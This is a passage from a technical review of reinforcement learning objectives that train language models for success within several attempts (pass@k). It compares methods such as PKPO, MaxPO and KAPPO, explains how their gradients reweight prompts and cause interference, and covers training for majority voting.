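Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with PKPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training for the best of two attempts with each method. They drew 1,024 responses to each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@256 was 2.4% higher with MaxPO on the Llama model and 5.2% higher on the Qwen model. GRPO was competitive with very few attempts but fell behind as the number grew. On the Llama model, estimated gradient variance at the end of training was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO. The estimate comes from the optimiser's running averages, so it is only a proxy for the variance of a single update.

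These results favour centring over keeping every weight positive, at least at $k=2$. In a simpler test with a known correct gradient, Takashiro and colleagues found that the leave-two-out baseline reduced variance more when there were more possible actions. This is encouraging for language models, which have many possible actions. With eight responses per batch, the baseline helped most at moderate values of $k$. As $k$ approaches the number of responses, few sets remain for calculating the baseline, so it becomes noisy.

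### What the models gained

The next table compares ordinary training with training for several attempts where results for both are available. Each pair of numbers is pass@1 followed by pass@k for the number of attempts in the third column. Tang and colleagues trained with $k=8$ and treated the responses as one set. The Walder and Karkhanis rows use PKPO with $k=8$ and 16 responses per prompt, and Chen and colleagues used 32 responses per prompt.

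| Source | Model and test | Attempts | Before training | Ordinary training | Trained for several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, CodeContests | 100 | – | 26.2 / 39.8 | 20.6 / 51.8 |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, TACO (hard) | 100 | – | 8.1 / 11.8 | 7.8 / 18.0 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 16 | – | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 16 | – | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 |
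| Walder and Karkhanis | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 (easy) | 16 | – | 3.3 / 8.0 | 29.7 / 43.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Enigmata | 8 | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, Enigmata | 8 | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 |

Training for several attempts gave a higher pass@k than ordinary training in every row, usually by five points or more, but it often lowered pass@1. The gain on CodeContests carried over to TACO, a separate programming benchmark. The gain was smallest for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where ordinary training had already raised pass@8 from 21.6% to 56.0%.

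On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, PKPO raised pass@1 along with pass@16, while ordinary training stalled. Over the whole run, the Llama model trained with PKPO solved 89% of the training tasks at least once, compared with 22% for the ordinarily trained model. Walder and Karkhanis attribute PKPO's advantage to better exploration.

They also tried the leave-one-out method of Tang and colleagues with all 16 responses as one set. It reached only 36% of the tasks and a pass@16 of 18%. When a batch has one correct response, this method differs from PKPO only by a constant factor. Once a batch has two, the leave-one-out method gives no signal, but PKPO continues to reinforce both. This may be why PKPO could turn occasional successes into reliable ones.

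Walder and Karkhanis report that on MATH and HumanEval the best training $k$ generally equals the evaluation $k$, but small differences in their figures may be noise. For any fixed model, each further attempt can add no more to pass@k than the one before it. Yet the ordinarily trained Llama model gained 0.07 points on HumanEval from a second attempt and 1.8 points from the third and fourth together. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so sampling noise could easily explain this, but it could also change which of two neighbouring values of $k$ looks best. The gains of five points or more at 16 attempts are much more reliable.

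The $k$ used in training also doesn't seem to need to match the $k$ used at inference exactly. The CodeContests model trained with $k = 8$ scored 6.6 points higher than the ordinarily trained model at ten attempts and 12 points higher at 100. Training with MaxPO at $k = 2$ also improved pass@256.

Developers can also change $k$ during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then with $k=1$. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it at every larger number of attempts they tested. Chen and colleagues trained a 7B model for several attempts and then switched to ordinary training, which raised its Enigmata scores to 30.8% pass@1 and 40.6% pass@8. Much of that gain came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9% in the second stage. With the same sequence, the 32B model reached 46.8% pass@1, compared with 45.2% for ordinary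 training alone.

These sequences may work because the first stage keeps alternatives available for the second to build on. The extra training steps alone could also explain the gain. Giving ordinary training the same total number of steps would test this directly. Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 on maze puzzles stopped improving in the later stages of ordinary training, which makes the extra steps a less likely explanation.

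### Rollouts and variance at large k

Generating rollouts, the responses sampled during training, takes a large share of the computation. For small $k$, PKPO, RSPO and MaxPO need no extra rollouts, because group-based reinforcement learning often draws 16 or 32 per prompt anyway and these methods only change how each one is weighted. Larger $k$ requires more, since an unbiased estimate needs at least $k$ rollouts per prompt, and MaxPO needs at least $k+1$.

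Drawing only the minimum of $k$ responses per prompt works poorly in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained for four attempts with 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt. Four gave the worst results and 32 the best, though 32 also meant generating eight times as many responses in each step as four. They recommend drawing at least $2k$. By that rule, training directly for 100 attempts would take at least 200 responses per prompt, and training for eight would take at least 16.

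Walder and Karkhanis also find that variance rises as $k$ approaches $n$, because there are fewer distinct sets to average over. In their experiments on MATH with Gemma 2 9B, training directly for 16 attempts by using all 16 responses as one set gave a pass@16 of 44.8%, while PKPO with $k=8$ gave 48.4%. Training for fewer attempts than the system will make can therefore work better than training for the exact number with a noisy gradient.

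A developer can avoid the limit on $k$ by accepting some bias. Zhang and colleagues describe a simpler estimator that calculates the failure rate from all $n$ responses and raises it to the power $k-1$. It works for any $k$, even one larger than $n$. But when $n$ is small and $k$ is large, a small error in the failure rate causes a large error in the weight.

Larger $k$ can also slow training. Chen and colleagues found that the reward on maze puzzles eventually reached a high level with $k$ set to 4, 8 or 16, but rose more slowly for larger $k$ because the advantages were smaller. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-6}$ made training with $k=8$ faster than with $k=4$ at the original rate.

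Tang and colleagues saw a related effect on MATH. Training for several attempts achieved a higher pass@k than ordinary training at the same KL divergence from the reference model. But its sparser signal moved the policy less in each step, so ordinary training could still be ahead after the same number of steps. On the MATH test set, ordinary training remained competitive at pass@4, although the specialised methods had done slightly better on the training problems.

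## Which prompts gain and which lose under a k-attempt objective

In many experiments, models trained for pass@k solved more problems than ordinarily trained models when given several attempts, but fewer when given only one. Much of this trade-off comes from how a k-attempt objective divides training effort among prompts.

### The weight on each prompt

Let $p$ be the probability that one response to a given prompt is correct. Pass@k for that prompt is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

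$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta p$ is the gradient of pass@1, so on a single prompt the gradients of pass@1 and pass@k differ only by the weight $w_k(p)=k(1-p)^{k-1}$. As with InfAlign's best-of-N reward, improving one attempt helps only if all the other attempts fail, which happens here with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$.

With $k=8$, the weight is about 5.6 for a prompt the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Ordinary training gives both a weight of 1. The pass@8 weight drops below 1 at success rates above about 26%, and the pass@64 weight does so above about 6%. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weights would average exactly 1 for every $k$. The objective would then shift weight from prompts the model often solves to those it rarely solves, without changing the total.

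### Does reweighting help the model explore?

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues from this formula that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on answers that a program can check.) A low pass@1 with a high pass@k shows that a model can find solutions it doesn't reliably produce. But multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't give the model a new direction to search in. If every response in a batch is wrong, the estimated gradient is zero, even with a weight of 8. On prompts that the model nearly always solves, the weight approaches zero, so Yu considers drawing $k$ samples there redundant.

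The argument is correct for prompts that the model never solves. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) prove that if the reference policy has no chance of a correct answer, the ideal policy under a KL penalty is the reference itself for every $k$. Prakash and Buvanesh saw this in practice when every algorithm they tested failed on the graphs that their model initially never solved.

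*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) also examined hard problems for which the model samples no correct response. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) summarises *POPE* as concluding that pass@k training neither overcomes this difficulty nor prevents easy problems from interfering with learning on hard ones. Qu and colleagues instead guide the model's exploration on the hard problems.

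Pass@1 also has zero gradient on these prompts, however, so they are no reason to prefer it. The two objectives differ on prompts that the model solves occasionally. Suppose it solves a prompt 1% of the time and training draws 16 responses. The batch contains a correct response about 15% of the time under either objective, but pass@8 then gives that response about 7.5 times the weight that pass@1 does. This could matter a great deal when the same updates also train the model on many easier prompts. In Walder and Karkhanis's experiment on ARC-AGI-1, for example, training for eight attempts made progress where ordinary training stalled. Although reweighting doesn't itself produce correct responses, it can make the model learn more from the few it has, and what it learns may carry over to other prompts.

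Yu also gives a theorem about "exploration vanishing". Suppose a prompt has two kinds of correct solution, one that the model already produces and another with probability below $\epsilon$. A batch of $k$ samples contains the second kind with probability at most about $k\epsilon$. If it doesn't, training reinforces only the first kind, and as the probability of that kind approaches 1, pass@k and pass@1 converge.

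This is a reasonable description of sharpening, but it is weak evidence against pass@k training in particular. The update in the proof leaves out the weight $w_k(p)$. With $k=8$, that weight has dropped to 0.06 by the time the familiar solution reaches 50%, so pass@k training slows this concentration more than ordinary training does. In the theorem, the gap between pass@1 and pass@k closes because both reach 1, which is a success on that prompt. Losing the second kind of solution is a problem only if it hurts the model on other prompts, and the theorem considers only one prompt.

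The claim that the two gradients are collinear also applies only to a single prompt. A model learns from many prompts at once, and if their gradients point in different directions, changing their relative weights changes the direction of the sum.

### Other training methods as prompt weights

Reweighting prompts is also common outside pass@k training. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that many algorithms for right-or-wrong answers amount to maximising some function $F(p)$ of the success rate $p$, called a surrogate reward. The weight on a prompt is then the slope $F'(p)$.

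To find the slope, they write an algorithm's update as $\omega_+(p)$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over correct responses, minus $\omega_-(p)$ times its average over wrong ones. With many responses per prompt,

$$F'(p)=\frac{\omega_+(p)}{p}+\frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}.$$

For GRPO, both $\omega_+$ and $\omega_-$ equal $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives $F'(p)=1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $F(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p$. GRPO already favours prompts with $p$ near 0 or 1, because it divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation. Pass@k Training, the version for several attempts by Chen and colleagues, maximises $\tfrac2k\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}k}$. All these functions reach their maximum at $p=1$, but they differ in which prompts they prioritise during training.

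The next table compares the weights that these formulas imply. Each figure is relative to a prompt that the model solves half the time.

| Quantity that training increases | Solved 1% of the time | Solved 5% | Solved 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (single responses) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ (GRPO) | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| GRPO with updates multiplied by $1-p$ | 9.9 | 4.4 | 0.33 |
| Pass@k Training, $k=8$ | 28 | 12 | 0.008 |
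| pass@8 | 119 | 89 | 0.00001 |
| $\log p$ (maximum likelihood) | 50 | 10 | 0.56 |

The third row is a common way to emphasise hard examples. Training for the Kimi 1.5 language model achieved the same effect by choosing prompts in proportion to $1-p$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret this weighting as adding a regulariser, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, to $\arcsin\sqrt p$. The regulariser is largest at $p=0.5$, so it discourages the model from perfecting prompts that it can already solve. They also show that GRPO adapted directly to two attempts maximises the same function. Emphasising hard prompts in this way therefore trains the model for pass@2, up to GRPO's normalisation.

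The pass@8 objective gives almost no weight to prompts that the model usually solves. Chen and colleagues saw this as a possible loss of useful signal and proposed mixing the pass@k advantage with the ordinary one, in proportions that depend on the success rate $p$. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, with 16 responses per prompt and $k$ of 6 or more, this mixture is nearly the same as multiplying GRPO's update by $1-p$, so it hardly depends on $k$ in that range.

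The last row gives a gentler preference for hard prompts. Matrenok and colleagues cite *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, or MaxRL (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), for a pass@k interpretation of maximum-likelihood training, which increases the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. The connection comes from the series $\log p=-\sum_{k\ge1}(1-p)^k/k$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k=\frac1p\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

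Maximum likelihood thus trains for every number of attempts at once, with less emphasis on larger numbers. It weights each prompt by $1/p$, which never falls below 1, so a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time still contributes.

A developer who samples $n$ responses can estimate the first $n$ terms of the series by averaging $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over only the correct ones. If a batch with no correct response counts as zero, the average has expected value $\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}\nabla_\theta p$. More samples bring the estimate closer to the maximum-likelihood gradient, but a prompt with $p=0$ still gives no gradient.

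The surrogate view describes an algorithm's average behavior with many samples. With few responses per prompt, the estimate of $p$ is noisy, and the actual weights can be far from those the formula gives. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also leave open which function $F$ works best. Their result weakens "only reweighting" as a criticism, because the phrase applies equally to GRPO.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

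Gradient weights describe a single step of training. Matrenok and colleagues find where training should end, by maximising pass@k minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. For right-or-wrong rewards $R$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(x)}\Big),\qquad \beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(x)=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}},$$

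where $p^*$ is the success rate of the optimal policy. This is the ordinary RLHF solution with a different penalty for each prompt. The penalty is strong on prompts that the final policy solves often and weak on those that it still finds hard.

The formula contains $p^*$ on both sides, but adding up the probabilities of all correct responses reduces it to one equation in one unknown:

$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1}=\beta\log\frac{p^*\,(1-p_{\mathrm{ref}})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(1-p^*)}.$$

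The left side falls as $p^*$ rises and the right side increases without limit, so the equation has exactly one solution. For $k=1$, it implies that training multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$.

This example uses $\beta=0.5$ and two equally common prompts. The reference model solves one prompt 50% of the time and the other 5% of the time. Solving the equation gives these results.

| Measure | Reference | Optimum for $k=1$ | Optimum for $k=4$ |
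|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the easier prompt | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Success rate on the harder prompt | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Average pass@4 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Average KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The policy trained for four attempts has a lower pass@1 and a slightly higher pass@4 than the policy trained for one. It also stays closer to the reference, and 94% of its divergence comes from the harder prompt, whereas the one-attempt policy's divergence comes about equally from both prompts.

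At this $\beta$, single-attempt accuracy is higher under the $k=4$ optimum than under the $k=1$ optimum for the few prompts that the reference model solves less than about 7% of the time, and lower for all others.

The comparison also changes with the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, the $k=1$ optimum solves both prompts almost every time, so its average pass@4 is about 1.00, compared with 0.98 for the $k=4$ optimum. But its average divergence from the reference is 1.84 nats, compared with 0.57 for the $k=4$ optimum. With a weak penalty and an ideal optimiser, pass@k training would therefore be mostly unnecessary on these prompts. The larger $k$ helps when the penalty or the length of training limits how far the policy can move.

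For graded rewards, Matrenok and colleagues show that the max@k optimum is ordinary RLHF with the transformed reward

$$S(r)=k\int_{-\infty}^{r}F_{\pi^*}(v)^{k-1}\,dv,$$

where $F_{\pi^*}(v)$ is the probability that a response from the optimal policy scores at most $v$. The slope at $r$ is $k$ times the probability that the other $k-1$ responses score no higher than $r$, so improving the best responses earns the most.

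This reward still depends on the unknown policy. If the reward is the calibrated reward $u$, however, there is an explicit solution. Let $f(u)$ be the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability, and let $F(u)$ be the share of the trained policy's responses that rank at or below $u$. The optimum satisfies

$$f(u)=C+\frac{F(u)^k}{\beta},$$

with $C$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta=0.5$ and $k=1$, training makes the best responses 2.3 times as likely and leaves the worst with 31% of their original probability. With $k=4$, the best become 2.8 times as likely and the worst keep 76%. InfAlign's exponential reward produces the same pattern, although its target is slightly different. InfAlign compares the policy's best response with the reference's best, whereas this objective compares it with a single reference response.

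### KAPPO, which trains on single responses

The optimum for $k$ attempts is also the optimum of an ordinary problem with adjusted penalties or rewards, so training doesn't have to sample responses in groups of $k$. Matrenok and colleagues use this in a method called KAPPO (@k Adaptive Pressure for Policy Optimization). Before training, it samples a fixed set of reference responses to each prompt, estimates $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and solves the equation for $p^*$. The developer can then use $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ as that prompt's penalty or multiply the reward for a correct answer by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$.

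In the example with $k=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, a correct answer earns 0.23 on the easier prompt and 1.14 on the harder one. These values stay fixed throughout training, while the gradient weight $w_k(p)$ changes as the model improves. Training with either leads to the same ideal policy, because the fixed values equal the gradient weights at that policy.

They tested both versions. DPO has no explicit reward, so it uses the adjusted penalties. A\*PO, a regression method that samples only one new response per prompt at each step, uses the adjusted rewards. GRPO also uses adjusted rewards, but its normalisation would cancel a constant multiplier on right-or-wrong rewards, so those need a separate adaptation.

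For mathematics, Matrenok and colleagues started with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base, partly to avoid models that had already undergone reinforcement learning for reasoning. They trained on MATH and tested on AIME 2026, a much harder set of problems published after both models. With A\*PO, the gains from training for $k=1$ shrank as the number of test attempts grew. Training for two or four attempts usually gained less than $k=1$ training when the test allowed one attempt, but it gained more when the test allowed many. DPO showed the same pattern with $k=2$.

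The pattern also appeared on programming tasks, where the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on LeetCode problems and tested on hard problems from LiveCodeBench. As the number of attempts increased, the starting model eventually caught up with the version trained for $k=1$, while the versions trained for more attempts kept a larger advantage over the starting model.

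Matrenok and colleagues also compared the A\*PO version with PKPO, Walder and Karkhanis's method, on the hardest level of MATH. The two performed about equally for $k=2$ and $k=4$ after the same number of prompt batches, although KAPPO sampled one new response per prompt and PKPO sampled $k$. Calibration added at most 5% to training time. This is good evidence that training can work without groups of $k$ responses. But PKPO's gradient estimates are noisiest when it draws only $k$ responses per prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that KAPPO would match PKPO if PKPO drew 16.

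KAPPO's calibration is hardest on the prompts that matter most, those with low success rates. A prompt with a 1% success rate gives no correct answer in 16 samples about 85% of the time, and an estimate of $p_{\mathrm{ref}}=0$ would imply that training cannot help. Matrenok and colleagues use the same number of calibration samples for every prompt and suggest that allocating them better would reduce the noise. For the programming tasks, they optimise the best rank instead of the best raw score. The formula for ranks assumes that scores never tie, which is only approximately true when the score is the share of tests passed.

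These results support Yu's description of pass@k training but not the recommendation against it. KAPPO only reweights prompts or rewards, and this was enough to produce the behaviour developers want from pass@k training.

### Why pass@1 can fall below the starting model

Matrenok and colleagues prove that the KL-regularised optimum has a higher single-answer success rate than the reference, $p^*>p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, for every $k$, provided that the reference sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The lower pass@1 in the table for $k=4$ is therefore still a gain over the reference, but a smaller one. Many reported drops in pass@1 from pass@k training may also be smaller gains, since they compare a model trained for several attempts with an ordinarily trained one. In Chen and colleagues' Enigmata experiments, where scores before training are available, both kinds of training raised pass@1 far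 above its starting value.

The theory does not explain an actual fall in success rate, because it assumes that the policy can change its answers to one prompt without affecting any other. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. Barakat and colleagues say that two prompts interfere negatively if a small update that raises the success rate on one tends to lower it on the other. This means that the gradients of the two success rates have a negative inner product, $\langle\nabla p(x),\nabla p(x')\rangle<0$.

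Let $J_1$ and $J_k$ be average pass@1 and pass@k over all prompts. The agreement score of a prompt is $a(x)=\langle\nabla p(x),\nabla J_1\rangle$. It is negative if training on that prompt alone would lower average pass@1. A small pass@k update changes pass@1 in proportion to

$$\langle\nabla J_k,\nabla J_1\rangle=\mathbb E[w_k(x)\,a(x)]=\mathbb E[w_k(x)]\,\|\nabla J_1\|^2+\mathrm{cov}\big(w_k(x),a(x)\big).$$

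The first term on the right is never negative. Pass@1 falls when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the first term, so prompts with large weights must tend to have gradients that oppose the average gradient. Hard prompts alone don't lower pass@1. If every prompt's agreement score is zero or positive, the two gradients cannot conflict for any $k$.

An artificial example from Barakat and colleagues shows the mechanism with one easy prompt and one hard prompt, which share the same two possible answers but have different correct ones. The model solves the easy prompt about 86% of the time and the hard one about 10%. The prompts look almost identical to the model, so making the right answer to one more likely also makes the wrong answer to the other more likely. For $k=10$, the objective weights the hard prompt by about 3.9 and the easy one by less than a millionth, so the hard prompt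 determines almost all of the update. One large step raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

Increasing $k$ can create a conflict that is absent for smaller values. Suppose a share $q$ of prompts have agreement scores of $-m$ or lower, and that the model's success rate is at most $\varepsilon$ on those prompts and at least $\delta>\varepsilon$ on all others. Barakat and colleagues prove that the gradients conflict whenever

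$$q\,m\,(1-\varepsilon)^{k-1}\;>\;(1-q)\,G^2\,(1-\delta)^{k-1},$$

where $G^2$ is an upper bound on the size of any agreement score. Since $\delta>\varepsilon$, the right side shrinks faster than the left as $k$ grows. If 10% of prompts conflict with $m=G^2/10$, and the success rates are at most 5% on those prompts and at least 50% on the rest, a conflict is certain from $k=9$. Doubling the conflicting share to 20% lowers this to $k=7$. Real success rates rarely separate so cleanly, and Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail. The covariance formula doesn't need it.

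### Interference in mathematics and code

Barakat and colleagues first measured gradients on MATH problems without training. They used two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, based on Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, and drew 32 responses to each of 2,000 problems. They kept only problems that each model solved very rarely or very often. For the Llama model, one selection had 86 hard problems and 464 easy ones. The average agreement score was positive with equal weights and negative with the pass@k weights. All the other cut-offs they tried for this model gave the same sign. The Qwen model showed the same reversal with only 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones.

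Removing the problems of medium difficulty makes a conflict easier to find, and the calculation covered only the final hidden layer. The estimates are also noisy. With $k=32$, a problem that the model solved once in 32 responses has a weight of about 12. The reported weights imply that the Llama model solved 38 of its 86 hard problems only once, so the gradient for each of these depended on a single correct response.

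A training experiment by Barakat and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs, each with 2,000 MATH problems, and tested it on 500 other problems. They updated only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model. The last column below is the cosine of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when they conflict.

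| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell 2.4 points below the starting model and pass@8 rose by 1.65, each with a 95% confidence interval of about half a point either way. The gradients were almost perpendicular at the start and came into conflict as training continued. These results are what we would expect from interference, but the reported experiment has no matching run trained for pass@1, so some of the fall could come from the training setup. For example, any further training might have made this already tuned model slightly worse at single answers. The experiment also covers only one small model, one benchmark and one value of $k$.

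The evidence on code consists only of gradient measurements. Negative interference occurred in 5.6% of problem pairs for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on HumanEval and in 23.3% for Llama 3.1 8B on 60 MBPP problems. On HumanEval, problems with low success rates tended to have negative agreement scores, as the explanation requires. But in the five most strongly interfering pairs, the model solved every problem at least 69% of the time. Pass@k gives such problems little weight when $k$ is large, so these pairs show that interference exists but not that pass@k training amplifies it.

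Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the largest weights, reducing the weight of prompts with negative agreement scores, or altering any update that would lower pass@1, but they have not tested these remedies in full training runs. A developer can already check whether the hard prompts in a training set oppose the average pass@1 gradient. Average accuracy alone doesn't reveal this, and training with the same $k$ can have very different results on two datasets with the same pass@1.

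### When a single attempt still matters

Chen and colleagues consider pass@1 more important in practical applications, even though they train for pass@k. Extra attempts take computation and can delay the answer. They also need a checker, and a system that handles both programming tasks and open-ended questions may be able to check only the programming tasks reliably. Barakat and colleagues add that a system with retries often still needs a dependable single answer to fall back on.

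In the training run above, the model lost 2.4 points at one attempt and gained 1.65 at eight. Suppose some requests get eight attempts with an exact check and the rest get one attempt. The trained model then solves more problems than the original only if at least 59% of requests get eight attempts. An imperfect checker would raise that share, because the system would solve fewer problems than its pass@8 indicates.

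## Majority voting, learned aggregation and several policies

Some systems have no checker when they answer a user, so a correct response in the batch is of little use unless the system can identify it. The system can choose the most common final answer, or it can have the model read its own attempts and write a new answer. Training for either procedure favours different responses than training for pass@k does.

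### What a vote rewards

Under majority voting, the correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer. In an example from Ousherovitch and Tewari, the correct answer has a probability of 35% and the most likely wrong answer has 10%. With 64 votes, the correct answer already wins more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training would keep pushing the 35% towards 100%, which would hardly change the system's final answer.

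Under majority voting, making the correct answer more probable helps most when it is slightly less probable than the leading wrong answer. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 34% of the time, and many other answers rarely, a vote over 64 samples picks the correct answer about a third of the time. Moving four percentage points from the leading wrong answer to the correct one raises that to about two-thirds.

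The effect on each prompt is easiest to calculate when there are only two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability that a response is correct. A majority vote among nine responses succeeds when at least five are correct, and the derivative of its success rate with respect to $p$ is $630\,p^4(1-p)^4$. This derivative is the prompt's weight in training. For pass@9, the corresponding weight is $9(1-p)^8$.

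| Chance that one response is correct | Weight for single responses | Weight for pass@9 | Weight for a vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.9 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.0006 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1 | below 0.0001 | 0.04 |

Both objectives give little weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves. They treat hard prompts in opposite ways because an exact checker can pick out one correct response among nine, while that response would have little effect on a majority vote.

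### A gradient for majority voting

Tang and colleagues give each response credit for the difference its vote makes. If $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are the final answers and $r$ is the reward of the winning answer, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=r\big(\mathrm{maj}(a_1,\dots,a_k)\big)-r\big(\mathrm{maj}(a_1,\dots,a_{i-1},a_{i+1},\dots,a_k)\big).$$

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the correct answer wins by five votes to four. Removing a correct vote would leave a tie, so each correct response gets an average advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0. If the wrong answer wins five to four, each wrong response gets −0.5. At six to three, removing any one vote doesn't change the winner, so every advantage is 0.

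According to Tang and colleagues, a batch gives a signal only when the leading answer is ahead by exactly one vote, but if ties are broken at random, an exact tie gives a signal too. Either way, the model learns nothing from most lopsided batches. With nine responses and two possible answers, 49% of batches give a signal when $p$ is 50%, but only 0.8% do when $p$ is 10%.

They also tested the version that subtracts the average advantage, which here trains for a vote among $k-1$ responses instead of $k$. This bias can be harmless. For example, with two possible answers and ties broken at random, a majority vote among three responses is exactly as accurate as one among four.

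Tang and colleagues found little benefit in their experiments. They trained an 8B Llama 3 model on MATH with four responses per problem. On the training problems, the voting method was slightly ahead of ordinary training in both single-response and four-vote accuracy, mostly because of the harder problems. On the test problems, the voting method was slightly behind, while its centred version was slightly ahead once the policy had moved far from the reference. A 70B model trained on the harder HARP problems did about equally well with all three methods. Ordinary training is hard to beat here because raising the probability of the correct answer also helps that answer win votes, and because it provides a useful gradient on many batches where the voting gradient is zero.

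### Compute Aligned Training

Ousherovitch and Tewari derive voting and several other objectives from one formula, in a framework they call Compute Aligned Training. They treat an inference-time procedure as an operator on the policy. Supervised training then minimises $-\log\tilde p$, where $\tilde p$ is the probability that the procedure delivers the correct answer, instead of $-\log p$. They split the gradient of this loss into two parts:

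$$\nabla_\theta(-\log\tilde p)=w\,\nabla_\theta(-\log p)+\epsilon,\qquad w=\frac{p}{\tilde p}\,\frac{\partial\tilde p}{\partial p}.$$

The weight $w$ measures how strongly the model's probability $p$ affects the delivered probability $\tilde p$. If raising $p$ by 1% of its value raises $\tilde p$ by 0.5%, $w$ is 0.5. The remainder $\epsilon$ contains the effects of changing the probabilities of all the other answers. The method drops $\epsilon$, so training only multiplies each ordinary update by $w$ and needs no extra samples. Reinforcement learning maximises $\tilde p$ rather than its logarithm, so its weight is $\partial\tilde p/\partial p$.

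For pass@N, $\epsilon$ is zero because the choice of wrong answer makes no difference, and the supervised loss is the same as Direct Coverage Optimization. For majority voting, $\tilde p$ depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Ousherovitch and Tewari replace the real vote with a fixed threshold, counting it as a success if at least $m$ of the $N$ responses are correct:

$$\tilde p\approx\sum_{i=m}^{N}\binom Ni p^i(1-p)^{N-i}.$$

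A strict majority always wins, so $m$ never needs to be more than one vote above half of $N$. It can be much smaller when the wrong responses are split among many different answers. The developer has to choose $m$ by trial and error in supervised training, but can estimate it from the sampled responses in reinforcement learning.

Supervised training gives hard prompts far more weight than reinforcement learning does. With $N=9$ and $m=5$, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time has a weight of 4.6 in supervised training but 0.04 in reinforcement learning. The difference comes from the logarithm in the supervised objective, which rewards proportional improvement even when the vote will almost certainly still fail. As $p$ approaches zero, the supervised weight approaches $m$, so the squared size of an update can be up to $m^2$ times the ordinary one. Ousherovitch and Tewari warn that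 this makes voting objectives unstable for large $N$.

The fixed threshold also ignores how probable the strongest rival answer is, so a correct answer at 30% gets the same supervised weight whether that rival has 34% or 3%. Ousherovitch and Tewari prove that a small enough update still lowers the true loss if $\epsilon$ is shorter than the part they keep. To argue that the two parts usually reinforce each other, they assume that when the correct answer's probability rises, its rivals' probabilities all fall proportionally, which they describe as idealised. Replacing the vote with a threshold adds a further error that their proof doesn't cover.

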